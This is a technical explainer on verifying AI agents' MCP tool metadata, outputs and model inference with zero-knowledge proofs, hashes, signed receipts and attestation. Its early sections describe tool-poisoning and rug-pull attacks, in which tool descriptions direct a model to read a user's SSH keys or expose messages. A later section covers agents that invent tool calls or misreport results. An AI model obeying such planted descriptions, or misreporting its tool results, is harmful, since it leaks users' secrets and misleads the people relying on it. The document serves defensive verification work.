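# Zero-knowledge proofs for checking AI tool metadata and agent computations

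## What zero-knowledge proofs do and why agents and their tools need checking

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985. Digital currencies such as Zcash later used it to hide payment details. More recently, researchers have applied it to AI agents, programs in which a language model plans a task and calls outside software to carry it out.

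An agent reaches that software through tools, which might query a database or send an email. Many agents find and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. Each tool gives the agent metadata: a name, a description and the inputs it accepts. Whoever runs the agent mostly trusts this metadata and the tool's results without checking them. A zero-knowledge proof can replace some of that trust with a check. What happens during a tool call determines which parts a proof can check and how much overhead it adds.

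### One tool call through MCP

Suppose a user asks an agent about the weather in New York. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the page of the current specification that governs tools, lays out an exchange of this kind:

1. The client, which is the software connecting the model to outside servers, sends a `tools/list` request. The server answers with its tools. One entry has the name `get_weather`, a one-line description in English, and a schema (a formal description of the permitted inputs) that requires a text field called `location`.
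2. The client places these entries in the model's context, alongside the user's question, and the model picks a tool.
3. The client sends a `tools/call` request with the name `get_weather` and the argument "New York".
4. The server returns a line of text giving 72°F and partly cloudy skies. The client hands it to the model, which writes the answer.

Trouble can start at step 2, because the client treats the tool's description as data but the model treats it almost as an instruction. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MINDGUARD*, describe an attack that exploits this, called tool poisoning. A malicious server registers a harmless-looking tool whose description includes an order to read the user's SSH file, which holds login keys, before creating any directory. When the user asks for a new directory, the model follows the description and calls a legitimate file-reading tool on a different,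 honest server. The poisoned tool never runs, so software that monitors the behaviour of running tools does not detect the attack. *MCPTox* (2025) tested such descriptions using tools from more than 45 real servers and found an average success rate of 36.5% across models. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini and attributes the figure to the model's skill at following instructions. Those models are well behind today's, so the percentages are out of date, but the attack mechanism still exists because models still receive descriptions as text.

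Even a user who reads a tool's description carefully before approving it has approved only the version they read. The server may return a different description at the next `tools/list` request, which security researchers call a rug pull when the change is malicious. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, recounts a demonstration against WhatsApp in which a malicious server advertised a benign instruction at installation, switched to a hostile one after its second use, and got the client to expose the user's messages. MCP has a notification for changed tool lists, but the specification only recommends that servers send it, and only to clients that have subscribed. A malicious server is unlikely to send it.

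The result at step 4 also needs checking, because nothing in it shows that the server consulted a weather station. A tool may declare an output schema, and the client can check the reply against it, but a made-up 72 would pass that check just as a measured one would.

When a tool uses a language model, or an agent rents its model from a provider, the customer also has to trust that the provider ran the model it advertised. A cheaper model would return text of the same form, so the form of the output would not reveal a substitution. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a central problem of outsourced machine learning, since a provider could fabricate an answer, take a shortcut or use an unintended model without the client knowing.

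### How much tools actually change

The best census of MCP so far suggests that ordinary, unannounced change is far more common than attack. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) collected the whole public MCP registry in August 2026, which held 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records. Of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one version, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or network endpoint. For 40.6%, at least one change was silent: every identifier stayed the same while the wording or the destination changed. Under an unchanged name, 370 servers had redirected their endpoint to a different host. Kraishan assumes that most of these moves were routine migrations, but argues that neither the registry nor a client has a way to distinguish a migration from a takeover.

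The 51.1% figure makes the typical server look less stable than it is, because it excludes servers with only one version. The same 4,547 servers make up about 21% of the whole registry. That fits reasonably well with *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026), which followed the registry for 89 days and found that about three quarters of the servers never changed. Within 30 days, 11.9% changed some field of their record, and only 3.3% changed their description. The most active 5% of servers produced 61% of all changes.

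As each author points out, neither study covers the tool definitions that the model receives, because the registry holds a short description of each server (100 characters at most) but not the definitions. There is less evidence about the definitions, and it looks worse. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) compared the first and latest versions of servers and found that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and deprecated another 22.1%. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what tools do by sending the same inputs to 59 tools on 16 real servers over eleven weeks. Seven tools changed their responses even though the software versions were pinned. A client that compares definitions would have missed a change of this kind, because a tool's behaviour can change while its definition stays the same.

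Kraishan's scanner found no deliberate poisoning in the 14,353 servers whose source code he could fetch, which puts the rate of overt poisoning below about 0.03%. The scanner matches text patterns and would miss disguised instructions, so this limit applies only to overt poisoning. Given how rare overt poisoning appears to be, a client that verifies that a tool still matches its approved version will mostly catch unannounced updates, and perhaps only occasionally an attacker.

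### What the specification says about signing and pinning

The current MCP specification, dated 28 July 2026, gives a client very little with which to verify tool metadata. On the *Tools* page, a tool definition has seven fields (name, title, description, icons, input schema, output schema and annotations), none of which carries a signature, a hash or a pinned version. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which lists the differences from the November 2025 revision, includes no signing or pinning of tool metadata. Two of the changes would still help someone build such a check. Servers should now return their tools in a consistent order, a change made for caching, and a tool list may no longer vary from one connection to the next. The list may still vary with the caller's permissions, so two users can legitimately receive different lists.

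In the Model Context Protocol, annotations are optional labels that describe a tool's behaviour, and clients must treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The maintainers wrote on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog in March 2026 that they chose to call every annotation a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it. Servers also state their own identity, which the documentation for the protocol's Python toolkit calls "self-reported and unverified" and reserves for display, logging and debugging.

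MCP relies on TLS, the encryption that protects ordinary web traffic. TLS stops an outsider from altering a tool description on its way to the client, but it doesn't stop the server from changing the description later. The NSA called MCP "unaware of message integrity" and advised organisations to put signatures inside the messages.

One proposed remedy would have clients record a hash of each tool and refuse any tool whose hash has changed. That proposal was still open on 1 May 2026, according to MCP Hangar's *ADR-004*, a design note from an independent project, and the July list of changes does not mention it. Sharif (2026), in *MCPS*, an Internet-Draft from a security company, proposes signatures that cover the full tool definition. Even if the maintainers accepted one of these proposals, adoption would be slow because the protocol sets no date for retiring its older versions (*Remote MCP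 Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, 2026). MCP also has no standard field for carrying a zero-knowledge proof in a tool call, so Gopalakrishna (2026) had to invent one in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*.

### Provers, verifiers and three properties

Every zero-knowledge proof has a prover, who makes the proof, and a verifier, who checks it. The public claim being proved is called the statement, and the secret data that makes it true is called the witness. A company might prove the statement "the amount behind this sealed value is at most $10 million", with the amount as the witness.

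A proof system has to satisfy three conditions:

- Completeness: if the statement is true and both parties follow the rules, the verifier accepts.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, no cheating prover can get the verifier to accept, except with negligible probability. Many practical systems guarantee this only against provers with realistic computing power.
- Zero knowledge: the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true.

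To make the third condition precise, cryptographers show that someone without the witness could have produced a record of the whole conversation that looks exactly like a real one. If the verifier could have written the record alone, the verifier cannot have learned anything from it.

Gopalakrishna's worked example of Claus Schnorr's identification protocol shows all three with arithmetic small enough to do by hand. The base is $g = 2$, and its powers are taken as remainders after division by $p = 23$. These repeat after eleven steps, because $2^{11}$ leaves remainder 1, so exponents are taken as remainders after division by $q = 11$. The prover's secret is $x = 7$. The public value is $y = g^x = 2^7 = 128$, which leaves remainder 13. The prover wants to show that they know the $x$ behind $y = 13$ without revealing it.

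1. Commit. The prover picks a random $w = 3$ and sends $a = g^w = 8$.
2. Challenge. The verifier sends a random number, $e = 5$.
3. Respond. The prover sends $z = w + ex = 3 + 35 = 38$, which leaves remainder 5 after division by 11.
4. Check. The verifier tests whether $g^z = a \cdot y^e$. On the left, $2^5 = 32$ leaves 9. On the right, $13^5$ leaves 4, and $8 \times 4 = 32$ leaves 9 as well. The verifier accepts.

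Completeness is one line of algebra: $g^z = g^{w+ex} = g^w (g^x)^e = a \cdot y^e$.

The protocol is sound because anyone who can answer two different challenges after sending the same $a$ can work out the secret. With $e = 5$ the response is 5, and with $e = 2$ it is $3 + 14 = 17$, or 6 modulo 11. Subtracting one response equation from the other removes $w$ and leaves $-1 = 3x$ (modulo 11), whose only solution is $x = 7$. A prover who doesn't know the secret can therefore answer at most one challenge, which gives a cheat a one in eleven chance of success in this toy group. Real groups have around $2^{252}$ elements or more, which makes the chance negligible. Reusing $w$ is a well-known way to lose a key, because the same subtraction reveals the secret from two proofs with different challenges.

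The protocol is zero-knowledge because someone who doesn't know $x$ can write a valid record by running the steps backwards. They first choose the response and the challenge, say $z = 4$ and $e = 3$, and then solve for the commitment, $a = g^z / y^e$, which comes to 9. The record (9, 3, 4) passes the check because $2^4$ and $9 \times 13^3$ both equal 16 modulo 23. The live conversation convinces the verifier only because the prover has to fix $a$ before seeing $e$.

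### Removing the conversation

A live exchange works for two parties who are online together, but its record is poor evidence in an audit log. A third party who reads it later cannot tell whether someone forged it by choosing the challenge first and then computing a commitment to match. Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir introduced the standard fix in 1986. The prover computes the challenge as a hash of the public values and the commitment, $e = \text{Hash}(g, y, a, \ldots)$. A hash function turns any data into a short, unpredictable string, so the prover must settle on $a$ before learning $e$, even with no verifier present. The proof is then a single message, $(a, z)$, that anyone can check at any time.

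If the designer leaves $y$ out of the hash, a forger can pick $a$ and $z$ first, compute $e$, and then solve for some $y$ that satisfies the equation. The hash can also tie a proof to a particular use. Gopalakrishna's system hashes the identifier of the order under approval, the version of the rule, the names of both agents and a one-time number from the gateway that checks the proofs. A valid proof for one order therefore fails when an agent attaches it to another.

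### Commitments

Schnorr's protocol proves knowledge of a secret, but most claims about agents concern particular data, such as a description, a price or a set of model weights. The prover must first fix this data with a commitment, so that it cannot change between the promise and the proof. The commitment should be binding, which means the prover cannot later open it to different data. Where secrecy matters, it should also be hiding, which means it reveals nothing about the data.

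The simplest commitment is a hash. An operator computes the SHA-256 hash of a tool's definition, keeps the 32-byte result, and recomputes the hash whenever the server sends the definition again. Any change to the text, even a trivial one, changes the hash. Bharti once compared hashes of raw registry text with stored hashes made after trimming white space, and 34 of 781 records wrongly appeared stale. To hide a value that is easy to guess, such as a salary or a yes-or-no answer, the committer hashes it together with a long random string. Otherwise, an outsider could hash every candidate and look for a match. For data with many parts, a tree of hashes (a Merkle tree) lets the committer open one part and keep the rest hidden.

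A Pedersen commitment has more algebraic structure. It takes the form $C = vG + rH$, where $v$ is the value, $r$ is a random blinding number, and $G$ and $H$ are two fixed public points on an elliptic curve. In the toy group from before, multiplication replaces addition, so the commitment becomes $C = g^v h^r$, with $g = 2$ and $h = 3$. Committing to $v = 4$ with $r = 2$ gives $16 \times 9 = 144$, which reduces to 6 in that group. But $v = 1$ with $r = 1$ also gives $2 \times 3 = 6$. Every possible value of $v$ has some $r$ that produces 6, so the commitment is perfectly hiding, and an observer who sees the 6 can't tell which value was committed, even with unlimited computing power.

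The commitment is binding only if the committer can't find the relation between the two bases (here $3 = 2^8$), which is needed to compute the second opening. Anyone can find this relation in a group of eleven elements. On a real curve, nobody knows how to compute it in any feasible time, so the committer can't open the commitment to a value other than the original $v$.

Pedersen commitments also let anyone combine commitments to two numbers into a commitment to their sum without learning either number. A verifier who knows a public cap can likewise turn a commitment to $v$ into a commitment to the cap minus $v$. Range proofs build on this to show that a hidden number lies between two bounds.

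### From claims to circuits

Schnorr's protocol handles one kind of statement. To prove a statement such as "this output came from this program", the prover rewrites the computation as a circuit, a system of additions and multiplications over a finite set of numbers. Peng and colleagues define the circuit as a function $C(x, w)$ of a public input $x$ and a witness $w$. The prover shows that it knows some $w$ for which every output is zero. For example, the condition "b is either 0 or 1" becomes $b(b-1) = 0$. Sixteen such equations and one weighted sum describe a 16-bit number.

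Operations that a processor does quickly but that are awkward to express as algebra take many equations in a circuit. Comparing two numbers takes one machine instruction, but in a circuit it takes dozens of equations because the prover has to write out the numbers' bits. Hashing a page of text takes many thousands of equations. This is the main reason that making a proof takes so much more work than running the computation.

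A proof system has three algorithms. The first takes a circuit and generates a proving key and a verification key. The prover runs the second on the proving key, $x$ and $w$ to get a proof. The verifier runs the third on the verification key, $x$ and the proof, without needing $w$. In some systems the first algorithm uses secret randomness, and anyone who kept a copy of it could forge proofs of false statements. Cryptographers call this step a trusted setup. Teams usually run it as a ceremony with many contributors, which is safe if at least one of them destroys their share of the randomness.

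Most of the work on agents uses four families of zero-knowledge proofs. The Bulletproofs figures below are Gopalakrishna's medians for showing that one hidden number fits in 32 bits, measured on a single virtual core of a 2.1 GHz Intel Xeon. The other entries are rough orders of magnitude because times depend heavily on the circuit and the machine.

| Family | Trusted setup | Proof size | Time to prove | Time to check |
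|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groth16 | Yes, a new one for each circuit | 130 to 200 bytes for any circuit | Seconds for about a million equations on a desktop processor | A few milliseconds |
| Bulletproofs | None | 608 bytes | 6.2 ms | 1.0 ms |
| Hash-based proofs (STARKs) | None | Tens to hundreds of kilobytes | Often faster than Groth16 for large computations | Milliseconds to tens of milliseconds |
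| zkVMs | None, unless the last step uses Groth16 | Hundreds of kilobytes, or a few hundred bytes after a Groth16 step | Thousands of times the plain run, or more | Milliseconds |

Groth16 is a SNARK, a short non-interactive proof that takes much less work to check than the computation takes to repeat. It produces the smallest proofs of the four, but its users must repeat the setup whenever the circuit changes, which is a nuisance for tools that change as often as MCP tools do.

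Bulletproofs need no trusted setup, and the proofs stay small. Proving that a number fits in 64 bits rather than 32 adds only 64 bytes to the proof. But checking time grows in proportion to the size of the statement, so Bulletproofs suit a rule about a few numbers and would be a poor choice for a whole program.

Hash-based proofs rely only on hash functions and need no secret randomness. They should also remain secure against a large quantum computer, which would break the elliptic-curve assumptions behind Groth16 and Bulletproofs. However, hash-based proofs are hundreds of times larger, and whether that matters depends mostly on where the proof has to be sent.

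With a zkVM, such as RISC Zero, developers don't have to write a circuit. The zkVM's designers build one circuit for an entire simple processor, and developers compile ordinary programs to run on it. The proof covers every instruction the processor executed, including the many that a hand-made circuit would have skipped. So zkVMs are the easiest of the four to use and usually the slowest for a given task. Proving that a particular language model produced an answer generally requires a specialised system, because even a short reply involves billions of multiplications.

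### Integrity without secrecy

Peng and colleagues distinguish two benefits of zero-knowledge proof systems, and many uses need only one of them. First, checking a proof takes much less work than repeating the computation, so a client with little hardware can get some assurance about a result from someone with much more. Second, checking does not require the witness, so the prover's data stays private.

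A server sends a tool's public description to any client that asks, and a client that stored the approved hash can recompute it in microseconds, so a zero-knowledge proof would add computation but no assurance. In Gopalakrishna's main example, the data is confidential. A trading agent proves that a client's order, worth $7.35 million, is below a $10 million cap without revealing the amount. If the amount were not confidential, the agent that checks the rule could compare it with the cap directly, so the proof adds little beyond secrecy. It does not establish that the committed amount is the one in the order system, which Gopalakrishna regards as the binding limitation of the whole approach.

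Customers want evidence that the advertised model ran, and model providers want to give it without revealing the weights. A hash of the output doesn't prove which model produced it, and handing over the model would expose the weights.

Engineers blur this distinction by putting "zk" in front of many systems whose proofs are short and sound but do not conceal the witness. Several zkVMs hide their inputs only in certain modes. This doesn't matter to an operator who wants to know that a program ran correctly on public data, but one who plans to use private data, such as salaries, should check whether the software's default mode hides it.

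## Deciding what to prove and whether a proof is needed

Proof systems can only prove precise statements, but much of what people want to know about an agent is vague. The first step in planning a check is to write the claim as a sentence precise enough to be true or false. Often a hash or a signature is then enough to check it.

### Writing the claim down

*The Missing Layer in Agentic AI*, an article by the proof-technology company o1Labs, gives the example of a fund that runs a trading agent for an investor. The investor has set position limits and a list of securities the agent may never buy, and at the end of the quarter asks whether the fund kept to these rules. The fund could prove a statement such as "every order our gateway released this quarter was at most $10 million, and none was for a security on the list we fixed on 1 July", but nobody can prove that the agent traded sensibly.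 The statement is about the gateway, the software that checks each order, and does not limit what the agent can propose.

Four questions then narrow the choice of evidence:

- Who must be convinced? If it is only the operator, the operator's own logs will do. The investor has less reason to accept logs that the fund wrote about itself.
- What must stay hidden? The fund's positions reveal its strategy, and the investor also backs its competitors. If the investor could see the orders, the fund could simply send them with a signature.
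- Who might cheat? It could be a model that makes up a result, a provider that cuts costs or an operator who edits the logs. A check that catches one of these may do nothing about the others.
- How soon does the checker need the answer? A quarterly report can wait hours for a proof. An order waiting for approval can't.

Most claims about tools and agents fall into five kinds:

1. A tool's metadata has not changed since someone approved it.
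2. Some hidden metadata has a stated property, for example that no tool on a private list can send email.
3. A value obeys a rule, such as an order being below a cap.
4. An output came from stated code or a stated server.
5. An answer came from a stated model.

### Metadata that the checker can read

A client can check that a tool's description is unchanged by pinning its hash, which means storing the hash at approval and asking the user before continuing if a later hash differs. A zero-knowledge proof would add nothing, because the client already has the text it will pass to the model.

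The pinned hash still leaves the client trusting the original approval and the tool's behaviour, which can change while the definition stays the same.

Pinning sets off an alarm at every legitimate update. A publisher's signature helps, because the client can accept a new version if the same key signed it. But a publisher who turns hostile, or a thief with the key, can also sign a poisoned description. To avoid interrupting users over every wording change, a client might reasonably accept signed updates for harmless tools but require the exact hash for tools that can spend money or delete files. The same hash comparison works between organisations if an agent's identity certificate includes the hash of its tool list, which makes it a capability-bound certificate.

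### Metadata that stays hidden

A company may not want to show outsiders its full list of internal tools. If the checker needs to see only one entry, a Merkle tree is enough. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) describes a version in which each field gets its own random salt of at least 16 bytes. The company hashes each field's name, salt and value together, combines the hashes into a tree, and signs the root. To reveal a field, it sends the name, value and salt, along with the few neighbouring hashes the checker needs to recompute the root.

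This takes only a few hashes, but it reveals all of the chosen field and nothing about the rest. A checker who wants to know that no tool on the list can send money would need to see every entry. The company could instead let an auditor read the list and sign a statement about it, which takes little work if both sides trust the same auditor. A zero-knowledge proof is useful when they have no auditor they both trust. With any of these methods, the checker still has to trust that the list behind the commitment is the one the agent loads.

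### Rules on values, and signed receipts

A checker who is allowed to see a value can compare it directly with the rule, and the system that supplied the value should preferably sign it. If the value must be kept secret from the checker, a gateway that can see it can check the rule and issue a signed receipt. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, received three proposals for such receipts in 2026. All three are individual drafts that the IETF has not endorsed.

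Farley, who works for the receipt vendor ScopeBlind, proposes putting a proxy in front of an MCP server. For each call, the proxy signs the tool's name, the decision to allow or deny, the time and, optionally, a hash of the policy in force. Farley recommends keeping the policy check below 5 milliseconds. Anyone with the public key can check the receipt offline, if they got the key from a source other than the receipt, since a forger could include their own key. If the issuer publishes its policy files, anyone can also recompute the policy hash.

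An "allow" receipt shows that the proxy permitted a call, but Farley warns that it is not evidence that the tool ran. Each receipt can contain a hash of the one before it, which exposes a deletion from the middle of the chain. However, an operator with something to hide would most likely delete the latest receipts, and that leaves all the earlier ones valid.

The other drafts add witnesses. *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026) lets the party that delegated the call sign the same record as the agent. The two signatures commit both parties to one account of the call, but the parties may have colluded, or one may have signed without seeing what happened. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) describes how to register receipts in a transparency log run by another organisation, using an architecture that the IETF published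 in June 2026. Someone must still monitor that log to catch an issuer who shows different people different histories.

In every version, the checker relies on the signer having told the truth. In the fund's case, the investor would have to trust the fund's gateway, which they wanted to avoid. A predicate proof removes the need to trust the gateway's check of the rule. But the proof covers only the committed value, as Gopalakrishna stresses. The investor still relies on the fund having committed to the real order amount, unless a source the investor trusts signs the commitment.

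### Outputs from stated code or a stated server

The easiest way to check a program's output is to run the program again. If the program is deterministic, one rerun is enough, but the checker needs the code and the inputs.

Agent workflows are rarely deterministic, but *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) describes a way to check them by re-execution. The checker runs a disputed step several times on the committed input, measures how far each new output is from the claimed one, and accepts the claim if the median distance is below a threshold. With only one run, an unusual sample could make an honest operator fail the check or a dishonest one pass. If the step called a live service, the operator records the reply and the checker reuses it. For example, if the recorded reply from a weather server is "72°F", re-execution can show that the agent handled that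 value properly, but the checker has to trust that the server sent it.

If the server signs its replies, its signature answers that question. Most servers don't, and the zkTLS family of methods exists for them.

Hardware attestation is the usual choice when the inputs are private. A processor loads the program into a protected area, hashes it, and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer certifies. The checker compares this hash with the hash of the expected program. The program runs at close to its normal speed, so attestation adds far less overhead than proving the computation.

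Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, notes that attestation requires trust in the manufacturer's root keys, the firmware, and the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as timing. Attestation for models also requires particular GPUs and does not work on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. If those conditions are acceptable, attestation can replace a proof or complement one. Gopalakrishna combined the two, using attestation to cover how a program read a value and a proof to cover the rule, but he tested this only with a mock attestation authority.

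### Answers from a stated model

Model substitution is a real problem. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) cites an audit in which 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models gave outputs statistically incompatible with the official weights. A receipt from the provider does not help here, because the provider is the party suspected of substituting the model.

**Re-execution.** Running a model again on the same prompt rarely gives identical text. Rounding errors depend on the order in which a GPU adds numbers, and that order changes with the server's load. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one model on one prompt gave 80 different outputs, even though the model always picked its top-scoring token.

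Their method works around this. Many inference engines choose each token by adding random noise to the model's scores and taking the highest total. If the provider and the checker share the random seed, the checker can correctly predict over 98% of the tokens. When a token differs from the prediction, the checker measures how far its total falls below that of the expected token. Rounding errors produce small gaps, while a different model produces larger ones. Within 300 tokens, the method distinguished a model compressed to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly.

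The provider does no extra work. The checker reads the finished text in one pass, often three to five times as fast as generating it. But the checker needs the weights, the full prompt and the seed, and Song points out that a customer of a closed model has none of these.

**Statistical checks.** Bruckner's method needs only ordinary access to a model. The checker asks the model for one-word answers, such as a random number between 1 and 100, in four languages. Models give some answers much more often than others, so the distribution of answers works as a fingerprint, which the checker compares with one from a trusted deployment. Collecting fingerprints for 165 models cost $0.21 per model. With the full set of 40 prompts, the equal error rate was 7.3%, meaning that at one setting the test wrongly rejected 7.3% of genuine models and wrongly accepted the same share of impostors. With about 120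 queries, the equal error rate was 10.6%.

That is good enough to decide which providers deserve a closer look, but it provides no information about an individual answer. Bruckner also had to exclude models whose hidden reasoning cannot be switched off.

**Sampled traces.** A provider can also commit to all the intermediate values of a run and then reveal a few for inspection. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that committing to a run of Llama-2-7B took 5.8 ms, while proving with zkLLM, a zero-knowledge system from 2024, took 388.3 seconds. The sampled proof is larger, at about 3.4 MB compared with 183 kB for zkLLM, and it exposes some of the model's weights. Its security depends on the assumption that different models produce distinguishable internal values, which gives less assurance than a cryptographic assumption.

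### Verification from private inference

Some customers already use private inference, in which a provider runs a model without being able to read the prompt. Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, show that this secrecy can also reveal a substituted model. Their basic protocol has four steps:

1. A trusted party runs the genuine model on many short token sequences and publishes its raw output scores.
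2. The user picks one sequence, say three tokens long, and inserts the tokens at random positions in the prompt. A mask stops them from affecting the real text.
3. The provider runs the model on the encrypted prompt and returns the scores for every position.
4. The user compares the scores at the three secret positions with the published ones.

The provider can't tell which tokens are the test, so the test would detect a switch to a cheaper model. The scores differed by about 11 in total between repeated runs of the promised model, but by at least 471 after even one step of fine-tuning.

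The first protocol may miss a provider that skips part of the prompt. If three test tokens are added to a 128-token prompt and the provider skips one token at random, it escapes detection with probability 128/131, or about 98%, though it saves very little work. A second protocol addresses this by mixing one of 100 secret noise patterns into the real tokens. A small trained predictor is then used to recover the pattern from the output at every position, and a provider that skipped a token has at most a 1% chance of guessing the pattern.

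The predictor is right about 99% of the time. If its errors at different positions were independent, requiring a match at all 128 positions would reject about 72% of honest runs, so a practical version would probably have to tolerate some mismatches.

On Llama-2-7B with an A100 GPU, the second protocol took 22.1 seconds to produce one token, and zkLLM took 369.7 seconds. Nearly all of the 22.1 seconds goes to privacy, so verification takes little extra time only for someone who wanted privacy anyway. The tested scheme also splits the work between two parties who must not collude, and it assumes public weights, which rules out closed models.

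Private inference is getting faster. Gupta, Katz and Miers (2026), in *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference*, report a protocol 11 to 14 times faster than SIGMA, the private-inference system that Pal and colleagues used. The new protocol's servers do no more work than ordinary inference requires, but like SIGMA, it needs two servers that don't collude.

### The case for receipts instead of proofs

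*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) makes the most direct argument against zero-knowledge proofs for agents. Basu considers the claim that an agent's summary agrees with what its tools returned, which is outside the five kinds above. This claim is false if, for example, a user asks about emails from Alice, the tool finds three, and the agent reports five.

Basu's system, NabaOS, relies on the fact that the runtime, not the model, executes the tools. After each call, the runtime writes a receipt with the tool's name, hashes of the input and output, the number of results, and key facts such as the sender's name. It signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never sees. The model then writes its answer and labels each claim by its source, using categories from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy: direct observation, inference, comparison, outside testimony, absence,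 or no evidence. The runtime compares the claims with the receipts to detect invented calls, where the model cites a receipt that doesn't exist, and misstated results, such as a report of five emails when the receipt has three.

Basu tested this on 1,800 simulated agent responses in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish, of which 1,200 contained a planted error and 600 were clean. The strongest alternative was a small classifier trained on features of the response.

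| Planted error | NabaOS detected | Classifier detected |
|---|---|---|
| Invented tool call | 94.2% | 65% |
| Wrong count | 87.6% | 71% |
| Wrong fact | 89.1% | 68% |
| Inference presented as fact | 82.3% | 72% |
| False claim that nothing was found | 91.3% | 60% |
| Invented source | 78.4% | 58% |

NabaOS added about 12 ms per response and wrongly flagged 4% of clean responses, compared with 10% for the classifier. Responses it marked "fully verified" were correct 98.7% of the time.

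Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, but the six error types are equally common and their rates average 87%. The rates by language average 91%. Both breakdowns cover the same 1,200 responses, so one must be wrong. The errors were also planted by rule, so real hallucinations may be harder to catch. Even so, NabaOS performs much better than the alternatives whether its rate is 87% or 91%.

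The receipts have two weaknesses as evidence. First, the published signature formula leaves out the result count and the extracted facts, although Basu writes that changing the count would invalidate the signature. That is easy to fix, but the second weakness is part of the design. The signature is an HMAC, which uses the same secret key for signing and checking, so anyone able to check a receipt could also forge one. This is fine for a personal assistant that checks itself on its owner's behalf, but it would not convince the fund's investor.

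### Do the three objections hold?

Basu objects that proofs are too slow, that they need special hardware, and that a correctly run model can still be wrong.

The complaint about speed is fair for model inference. Pal and colleagues needed almost ten hours to prove a 100-token response with zkLLM. Newer systems are much faster but still too slow for a conversation. Even FlashProve, the most efficient one Song knows of, takes 71 to 93 times as long as the model takes to read the prompt. The complaint does not apply to a rule about one number, which Gopalakrishna proved and checked in 7 ms, less than the 12 ms that NabaOS adds.

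Hardware matters less than Basu suggests. When a customer rents a model, the provider makes the proof, and it already owns GPUs. The customer only has to check the proof, and Song's verifier checks an 8 MiB proof in 10.1 ms on an ordinary processor. A phone would need to make the proof only if it ran the model itself, and then its owner would have no provider to distrust. The remaining objection is cost, because somebody has to pay for the provider's GPU time.

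Basu is right that a correctly run model can be wrong. A model can answer "five emails" when the mailbox holds three, and the proof of inference will still be valid. But receipts have a similar gap, as Basu acknowledges, because a tool that returns false data still gets a valid receipt. Basu's objection also doesn't apply to a proof that an order is below a cap, because that claim doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

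So Basu's conclusion suits personal assistants, where invented results are the main danger. It is much weaker where the operator might lie, because the operator holds the signing key.

### The case for proofs

Supporters of proofs mostly have that second situation in mind. Kleppmann (2026), in *Announcing the Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI)*, imagines a manufacturer's agent looking for a supplier. The supplier's agent makes claims about its production process, but the records behind them are confidential and the two firms have never dealt with each other. According to Kleppmann, human auditors check such claims today, but they are too slow and expensive for agents that negotiate at scale.

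Kleppmann plans to combine many pieces of signed evidence. A steelmaker could prove from its bank records and invoices that it bought green hydrogen and renewable electricity but no coke, without publishing its accounts. It would also have to show that it wasn't reselling someone else's steel, and presumably that it had no other bank account. CCTI calls the idea a hypothesis. It has a £2.4 million grant from ARIA, a British public research funder, and its partners include the startup Light Squares.

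American Express engineers make a similar case in *Trust Without Disclosure* (2026). A buyer's agent has to show a vendor's agent that it is allowed to spend enough, but revealing the exact budget would weaken its negotiating position. They estimate that proving takes seconds to minutes and recommend proofs for work that can wait, such as checking credentials in advance. That estimate is too pessimistic for a simple spending limit. They also warn that a proof made with one toolkit may not verify in another, and that agents have no common standard for exchanging proofs. American Express, a payments company, stands to gain if people let agents spend money.

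o1Labs has the plainest commercial interest of the three, yet it sets the strictest test. It recommends proofs when someone who distrusts the operator needs convincing, the inputs are sensitive, and the work passes through several agents. Otherwise, it says, logs or a plain signature will usually do. The requirement for several agents seems too strict. Gopalakrishna's trading example involves a single check between two agents, and at a few milliseconds the proof is worth having for its secrecy alone.

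None of the three reports measurements from a working deployment, so they support their case only by argument. That argument is strongest when the checker distrusts the operator and cannot see the data. The table shows whether both conditions hold for each claim.

| Claim | Cheapest adequate evidence | What the checker still trusts | When to pay for a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable metadata is unchanged | Pinned hash (microseconds) | The original approval and the tool's behaviour | Never |
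| Hidden metadata has a property | One opened field of a Merkle tree, or an auditor's signature | That the agent uses the committed list | The relevant fields are secret and the parties share no auditor |
| A value obeys a rule | The value with its source's signature, or a gateway's receipt | The source or the gateway | The value is secret, the checker distrusts the gateway, and a trusted source vouches for the committed value (about 7 ms for Gopalakrishna's 32-bit limit) |
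| An output came from stated code | Re-execution, or attestation if the inputs are private | The recorded inputs, or the chip's manufacturer | The inputs are private and the checker won't rely on the manufacturer |
| An output came from a stated server | The server's signature | The server's honesty | The server doesn't sign its replies |
| An answer came from an open-weight model | Replay with a shared seed, as Karvonen and colleagues do | The checker's own copy of the model | The checker cannot run the model or see the full prompt |
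| An answer came from a closed model | Attestation, with Bruckner's fingerprints for routine audits | The chip's manufacturer, or that the provider treats audits like other traffic | The answer is valuable and the checker can wait |
| An agent's summary matches its tools' results | Basu's receipts (about 12 ms) | The runtime and the tools | An outsider needs convincing and the results are secret |

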